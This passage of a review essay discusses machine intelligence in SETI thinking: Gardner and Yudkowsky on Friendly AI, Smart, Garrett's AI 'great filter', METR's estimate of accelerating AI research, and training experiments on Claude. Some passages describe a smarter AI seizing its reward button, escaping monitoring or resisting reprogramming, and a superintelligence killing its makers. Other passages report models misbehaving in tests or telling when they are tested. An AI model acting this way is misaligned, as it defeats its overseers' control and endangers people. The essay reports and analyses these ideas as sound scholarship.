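He supports this with a calculation based on Moore's law, the observation that computing power for a given price doubles about every 18 months. If that trend continues, he says, a machine equal to one human brain would be followed within 50 years by one that surpasses the whole human population. The arithmetic is right, since 50 years allows about 33 doublings, which multiply the original by about ten billion, and there were nearly seven billion people in 2009. But he assumes that the trend will continue and that seven billion people are only seven billion times as capable as one. Total computing power is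 a crude comparison because people who divide up their work can achieve things that no number of isolated individuals could.

AI could lengthen or shorten L, the time during which a civilization sends detectable signals. A society run by machines might be less aggressive and so avoid destroying itself, which would lengthen L. The machines might also have less need or desire to communicate in ways we could detect, which would shorten it. Both could happen, because a civilization could survive for billions of years without signalling. A transmitter that repaired itself could also lengthen L by continuing to signal long after its makers had gone.

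Shostak leaves AI out of his final estimate because he cannot predict what machines would do. The omission weakens his case for human survival, which relies mainly on the distance between settlements. Distance helps protect the other settlements from a war or an epidemic on one world, but intelligent machines could travel between them more easily than people could.

### Gardner and Friendly AI

Gardner (2009), in *The Intelligent Universe*, considers how people could make a future dominated by machines safe for themselves. He begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that people were creating their own successors. Butler thought humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Gardner uses the term "Butler challenge" for the task of anticipating a culture that will outgrow us and steering it towards tolerating humans.

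Nobody can predict in detail what minds far beyond our own will do, but Gardner hoped for a rough forecast and some influence over the direction. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design another, in an "intelligence explosion". Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by about 2029 and the explosion to follow in the mid-2040s. Gardner took this to mean that humanity had only about three decades to prepare.

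He then discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California. Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for an AI built from the start to have goals that are benign towards people. The passage is an early discussion in a NASA book of what researchers now call AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

Yudkowsky thought that an AI might suddenly become much more intelligent. Researchers therefore needed to work out how to make a safe machine before they saw a dangerous one, and the mathematics might take years. After the sudden increase, they might be unable to monitor the machine, rewrite its program against its will, or control it by threatening force. If they controlled its behaviour with a reward button, a more intelligent machine could take the button from them.

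He considered an AI that does not want to harm people the indispensable safeguard. Other precautions could be useful, but he thought none would be safe without this one. He advised programmers to assume that an AI could change any part of its own program. A machine with benign goals would have no reason to replace them with harmful ones. If it ever wanted to become unfriendly, its makers had already failed, and stopping it from editing its program would only hide the failure.

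Gardner compares Yudkowsky's approach to putting Asimov's laws of robotics into a machine's program. The comparison is misleading, because a law can restrain a machine that would otherwise do harm, and Yudkowsky wanted a machine that needed no restraint. But Gardner fairly objects that nobody has any idea how to program lasting goodwill into something that might become billions of times more intelligent than a person. He still thinks researchers should try.

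Gardner's own proposal is to influence culture through "memetic engineering", the deliberate spreading of ideas that will steer a society's development. As a precedent, he cites the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who argued in 1925 that modern science grew out of medieval theology because the belief that a rational God had made an orderly world gave later researchers confidence that there were natural laws to find. Gardner infers that a view of the universe can shape a civilization for centuries, and he looks for one that would make advanced machines friendly.

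James Gardner's view of artificial intelligence comes from his "selfish biocosm" hypothesis, which proposes that highly advanced intelligence will eventually create new universes with physical laws that favour life. Life in those universes will evolve intelligence and create more universes. On this hypothesis, intelligence is how a universe reproduces, which would explain why the laws of ours allow life, and humans and machines both contribute to this shared project.

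Gardner acknowledges that machines might accept all this and still have no use for humans, which he calls the most difficult issue. He answers that time may run in a loop, so that the distant future helps to cause the past. Humans and machines would then continue to influence each other long after humans had lost their dominance. He hopes that this idea of a community across time would encourage machines to treat humans well.

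Even if time runs in a loop, the conclusion does not follow, because our past would have its effect whether or not the machines kept any humans alive, just as our extinct ancestors affected us. More importantly, Gardner does not explain how a worldview would constrain a machine's goals. Medieval theology influenced people who had grown up with it and already shared human motives. A machine could understand and even believe Gardner's cosmology and still pursue other goals.

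Ideas could affect machines indirectly, by changing what their builders try to make or by entering the material machines learn from. This is probably the most promising version of his proposal. But the builders would still have to turn the ideas into reliable goals, the technical problem Yudkowsky wanted to solve.

### Smart on mortal machines

The systems theorist John Smart, who also thinks universes may reproduce, offers the book's most elaborate account of where machine intelligence leads. He uses "evolution" for change that is unpredictable and produces variety, and "development" for change that follows a predictable course. Identical twins show both, since their fingerprints and the connections between their brain cells differ, but they grow up to look much alike. Smart suggests that the universe works similarly, so the details of each civilization would vary, but technological intelligence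 would appear as a normal stage of development.

He bases this on a trend towards systems that are smaller, faster and more densely packed. One of his measures, taken from Chaisson, is the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. In ergs, the figure is 2 for the Sun, 900 for plants, 150,000 for a human brain, 500,000 for modern society and 100 billion for a Pentium II computer chip of the 1990s.

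Smart says that computers exceed human society in energy flow by a factor of about ten million and could learn that much faster. At that speed, they might repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in 50 years, and humans would seem as motionless to them as plants seem to us. The listed figures give a ratio of only 200,000. He gets ten million by using a higher value for future computers and a lower one for society. Energy flow is also a doubtful measure of learning, since some engines have a higher figure than the brain in the same list.

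Smart nevertheless expects these machines to be mortal. An animal's body wears out, while the cells that produce its offspring preserve its genes with much less change. Biologists explain this as a trade-off, because energy used for repair is not available for growth and activity. Smart thinks every complex adaptive system divides the same way, into a durable seed and a disposable body. For a machine, death might mean archiving or deleting a design that no longer worked well, and he expects this to destroy much less information than human death does.

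Smart also thinks no machine could be all-knowing. In the 1930s the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Smart concludes that even the most advanced minds will have incomplete knowledge, will be unable to predict their own future discoveries, and will need unproven beliefs, as we do. This is a reasonable argument against calling them gods, but such limits give humans little protection, because a machine can have them and still be far more powerful than us.

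Smart's criticism of Gardner follows from the same ideas. Gardner suggests that earlier minds designed our universe and that our descendants may design others. Smart answers that no living thing redesigns its own development from scratch. Most large changes to an embryo's development are fatal, and no mind could foresee all the effects of altering a universe. Advanced intelligences could therefore make only small improvements in each generation of universes. If any existed before our universe, he would call them ancestors, with limits much like our own.

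Smart hopes to make artificial intelligence safe mainly through selection. People have bred domestic animals for about 10,000 years without understanding their brains, and he thinks we could similarly choose self-improving computers that are stable and live well with us. But breeders had thousands of generations to correct their mistakes. If machines learn millions of times faster than people, as he expects, we may have very little time to correct ours. He also expects advanced minds to behave more ethically, and cites a long decline in human violence, though that trend comes from people living with other people.

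Smart's final hypothesis is that advanced intelligence will turn inward, packing its computing into ever smaller volumes until it approaches the density of a black hole. Most writers expect it to spread through space instead. The physicist Seth Lloyd has calculated that a black hole would be the ultimate computer, because a signal could cross it in about the time it takes to perform one operation. Smart thinks our technology might approach this limit within hundreds of years.

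Clocks run slowly near a black hole, so a mind there could watch the rest of the universe's history pass quickly. It might then merge with minds from other civilizations and help to produce a new universe. Once inside the black hole, it could never return or send a message out. Smart offers this as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, because old civilizations would have left the visible universe instead of colonizing it.

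Smart admits that his larger theory is "a self-selected and suspicious fantasy" until researchers can test it more objectively. The theory's ending is especially speculative because it depends on black holes producing new universes, which nobody has observed, and on intelligence surviving the journey into one. Even if a black hole is the best possible computer, some civilizations might prefer to keep exploring or stay in contact with others.

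### The remaining chapters

The physicist Paul Davies gives machines a small role in his account. He expects our descendants, "natural or engineered", to spread through the galaxy, and speculates that a superintelligence may eventually merge with the universe. He is mainly interested in such minds as observers, because he thinks observations, including future ones, may have helped give the early universe its life-permitting laws.

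Other contributors write mainly about other subjects. Howard Bloom argues that evolution requires life to settle other planets, and the National Space Society's *Cosmos & Culture* quotes his blunt call to leave Earth. Douglas Vakoch, a psychologist at the SETI Institute, discusses how to explain evolution in messages to other civilizations. The historian David Christian wants to extend history back to the beginning of the universe. Palmeri (2009), in *Bringing Cosmos to Culture*, describes the astronomer Harlow Shapley's lifelong effort to explain what astronomy means for people.

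## Where the authors disagree and what the evidence shows

The SETI League, an association for people who search for alien signals, published a friendly review that describes the book as an attempt at "mighty subjects". *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a survey of ways to detect alien technology, cites Smart's chapter, and the philosopher Susan Schneider cites Dick's in *Superintelligent AI and the Postbiological Cosmos Approach* (2017).

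In a 2012 paper, Dick still listed the postbiological universe as one of three possible outcomes of cosmic evolution, beside a physical and a biological one. That is more cautious than chapter 14 of the 2009 book, where he calls it almost certain if civilizations last more than 1,000 years.

### What drives culture

Dick thinks culture moves towards greater intelligence because societies compete for it. Blackmore thinks culture moves towards whatever people and machines copy most, with intelligence as one result. Denning doubts that anyone has found a law general enough to support such forecasts.

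*Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (2022), by Peter Turchin and colleagues, reports the kind of test Denning wanted. The team used a database of past societies to compare 17 possible causes of large, complex states. Productive farming and military technology, such as iron weapons and cavalry, had the strongest support. Rivalry between societies, on which Dick relies, therefore looks important. But the result does not show that the winners were more intelligent or were trying to be. Dick's principle also covers knowledge, so he could count cavalry as knowledge, but then almost any useful invention would confirm the principle.

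Blackmore's description of machines has aged well. In 2009 she did not think any machine yet combined copying, variation and selection. *Machine Culture* (Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023) describes intelligent machines changing all three. Chatbots pass on what they have learned from human writing, other systems generate new works and strategies, and recommendation algorithms influence what people learn from one another. People still decide which systems to build and pay for, so these are not yet temes that could carry on without us. The change also doesn't show that copying is the driving force, because companies build the systems to be useful and profitable.

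The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He expects AI to make this worse, because people who consult similar models will have similar ideas. If he is right, a society could add a lot of intelligence and gain less knowledge than Dick expects.

Dick's principle also needs a measure of intelligence, and SETI researchers have hardly tried to develop one. In 2018 a committee defined intelligence, for SETI's purposes, as the capacity to build technology that astronomers can detect. *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* (2026) objects that this definition leaves out everything between the origin of life and the invention of radio. The paper counts 14 conference abstracts on searches for technology and only one on intelligence itself.

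The best test would be a case where the more intelligent option is not the one people adopt more readily, such as a choice between an AI assistant that improves its users' judgement and one that is simply more pleasant to use. Dick should expect societies that prefer the first to outcompete the others eventually, while Blackmore should expect the second to spread, whatever its effect on users. Several decades of such competition would provide better evidence than either author's examples from prehistory.

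### Whether every society will build minds greater than its own

Dick holds that a society will improve intelligence wherever it can, or suffer if it doesn't. Most contributors who discuss AI also expect machines to surpass people, but Denning distrusts any single story of history like this.

Societies sometimes refuse a technology. Many countries prohibit heritable genome editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on to their own descendants. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, and a court later jailed him. So a ban can fail once and still deter most people. These bans are a weak precedent for AI, though, because a country would wait decades for any benefit from editing embryos but could use better AI at once.

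Calls for restraint in AI have been more common than actual restraint. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading AI companies, now back calls to slow down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. Yet AI development at Amodei's company, Anthropic, has sped up.

The evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. With access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders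 cannot fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

A doubling in the rate of progress may mean that AI is helping researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose half of progress used to come from computing power and half from better software. If computing power keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

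Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model weights the two equally, so output rises with the square root of labour, and tripling output takes nine times the labour. New ideas also become harder to find. She therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that staff report informally. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

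This resembles the beginning of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. But the tenfold figure depends on assumed weights, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. The extrapolation also holds only if the gains continue as experiments become the scarce resource. Mowshowitz says METR has observed no bottleneck so far.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will determine how fast society changes. They see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked results and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This does not contradict METR's estimate, which is about how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not whether they can do research alone. An AI that cannot yet run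 a research project can still make the people who run it much faster.

Narayanan thinks this division of labour will last. He argues that AI may take over every task people can specify, but people will still handle the vaguer work between tasks, which will help them stay in control. He wants regulators to focus on preventing a closed loop in which AI builds its successors without people. He and Sayash Kapoor also argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) against treating AI as something like a separate species, which is how Dick's whole forecast treats it. A society could keep improving its AI for a very long time, as the Intelligence Principle requires, and remain biological.

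O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects on political grounds that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Dick had no commercial stake in superintelligence, but his principle also turns the choices of particular companies and governments into a law of culture.

The forecasts that Dick and Gardner borrowed have held up better than the principle. Tipler's "thirty-odd years" from 1994 end between about 2025 and 2033, and he may well be right within that range. Machines already surpass most people at many tasks with checkable answers, though the rejected papers suggest that they did not yet match good researchers at everything.

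Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by about 2029. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute conversations with a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time. When the researchers told the model to adopt a human persona, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. A long conversation with an expert judge would be a harder test, but Kurzweil's forecast looks sound. His date for the intelligence explosion, the mid-2040s, looks too late if Cotra's extrapolation is even roughly right.

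Dick allowed a thousand years for the biological phase. If faster progress means it usually lasts a hundred, the ratio of machine to biological civilizations should be ten times what he calculated. Faster progress doesn't support his claim about choice, because people still own and run today's machines. An agreement among all the leading developers to stop short of superintelligence, kept for decades despite real sacrifices, would be strong evidence against him. A pause by one country would not be, since he expects such a country to lose out to its rivals.

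### Whether machines lengthen or shorten L

Dick expects machines to outlast their makers by up to billions of years. Blackmore thinks runaway technology could destroy everything, including itself, and Shostak could not say whether AI would lengthen or shorten L, the lifetime of a technological civilization. The astronomer Michael Garrett has since made the most direct case for a short L. His 2024 paper, *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that AI is a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly every civilization before it spreads through space, and puts L at 100 to 200 years.

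Like Shostak, Garrett thinks settling other planets would protect a civilization, but they differ over timing. Garrett expects superintelligence within a few decades, but thinks self-sustaining settlements could take many decades or even centuries. In the meantime, rival states might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war by accident, or a superintelligence might kill its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus.

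He then applies the Drake equation. The three astronomical factors multiply to about 0.1, and he optimistically gives the next three a product of 0.1 as well, so the number of civilizations in the galaxy using radio at any time is N = 0.01 × L. If L is 100 to 200 years, N is only one or two, so it is not surprising that searches have found nothing.

Garrett's two dangers have different consequences for Dick's thesis. A nuclear war could destroy the machines along with everyone else, but a superintelligence that killed its makers would survive them, and the civilization would have become postbiological. The absence of such machines would then need explaining too. Martin Rees and Mario Livio had suggested that AI might have no urge to expand, but *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* argues that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators is unlikely to be so unambitious afterwards. Garrett's explanation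 therefore works only if nearly every civilization destroys its machines as well as itself, and he gives little reason to expect that.

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, puts the barrier earlier. He argues that once a civilization has machines that can run and repair an industry in space, probes become so cheap and useful that some civilizations will send them. A ten-kilogram probe at one per cent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy and could cross the galaxy in about ten million years. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the star systems within 100 light years. Ivliev infers that no stable old civilization within reach of us ever built such an industry.

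His calculations are stronger than the conclusion he draws from them, because he expects the probes to be small and quiet, and nobody has searched the solar system well enough to rule out a ten-kilogram object.

A civilization could also survive without spreading. *the fermi paradox implies domination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an extremely powerful AI might keep its civilization to a modest size. The civilization's lifetime, L, could then be very long, although its members might have little freedom.

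Garrett has also proposed an explanation that suits Dick much better. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces L with τ, the time for which we could detect a civilization:

τ = ln(Kmax ÷ Kmin) ÷ α

Kmin and Kmax are the lowest and highest levels of technology we can detect, and α is the growth rate of the civilization's technology. If the highest level is a million times the lowest, the logarithm is about 14. Technology that doubles every 100 years would then stay detectable for about 2,000 years, and technology that doubles every 25 years for about 500. Because faster growth shortens this period, searches will tend to find civilizations that develop slowly. Garrett admits that old beacons left running could last far longer than the formula implies.

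Both of his papers multiply a time by 0.01, so both predict one or two detectable civilizations when that time is 100 to 200 years. In the first paper the missing civilizations are dead, but in the second they may be thriving with technology we cannot recognize. We cannot tell from the silence which is true. The silence is evidence against civilizations that harness the energy of whole galaxies, because astronomers should have noticed them. It is much weaker evidence against civilizations like ours, whose stray radio signals would be very hard to detect even from nearby stars.

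Even good evidence for a short L would not show that AI was the cause. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) gets a similarly short L from engineered diseases. Suppose that a million people can each release a disease that would end civilization, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is then one in a thousand, and half of all civilizations end within about 700 years. At that rate, more than a third would still reach Dick's 1,000-year mark, and any that had become machines by then would be safe from disease.

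A confirmed signal or artefact from a civilization thousands of years older than ours would be strong evidence against Garrett's filter, but it might not confirm Dick's thesis. *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026) points out that calling something artificial requires knowing the context in which it arose, and astronomers might not know enough about another planet to tell machines from living things.

### What the successors would be like

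Dick calls the machines effectively immortal, while Smart expects them to die. Their views are closer than they sound, because Dick is thinking of the machines' knowledge and Smart of particular designs. Both views partly fit today's AI. Engineers can copy a trained model exactly, so it need never wear out, but companies regularly replace their models. It matters more to people whether good goals survive each replacement, and neither author says much about this.

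Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury extended Dick's Intelligence Principle in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006). Computers can process information with less energy where it is colder, so civilizations that value computing above everything else should drift towards the outer galaxy until matter becomes too scarce. Ćirković and Bradbury advised searchers to look there. Smart also starts from a drive towards more efficient computing, but he expects the machines to end up in black holes. Because the same motive can lead to such different places, the Intelligence Principle alone is a poor guide to where to search.

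Schneider accepts that the most advanced civilizations are probably artificial but questions whether they would be conscious. In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, she pointed out that people need conscious attention mainly for unfamiliar tasks and do practised ones almost automatically. A superintelligence might find so little unfamiliar that it had no use for consciousness. This is speculative, since nobody knows what consciousness is for. But it affects how we should feel about the universe Dick describes, though not his argument for it, because a universe full of brilliant machines might contain very little experience.

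Gardner hoped to make such machines friendly by spreading a suitable view of the cosmos, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to build benign goals into the machine. Recent training methods combine the two approaches to some extent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about how Claude should act and why also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not on separate audits.

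Stories and explanations did change how an AI model behaved, which gives Gardner some unexpected support. But they worked because engineers chose the material, trained the model on it and measured the results, and Gardner's cosmology of reproducing universes played no part. That method is much closer to Yudkowsky's project than to spreading a worldview through society.

Yudkowsky has become far more pessimistic since Gardner wrote. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, say that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very likely have the wrong goals, and they expect human extinction as a result. They want governments to take aggressive action to prevent it. The Claude experiments cannot refute this view because they tested models that people could still examine and retrain. Repeating the experiments on each more capable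 generation would show whether the benefits last, especially if the researchers can hide from the model that it is being tested.
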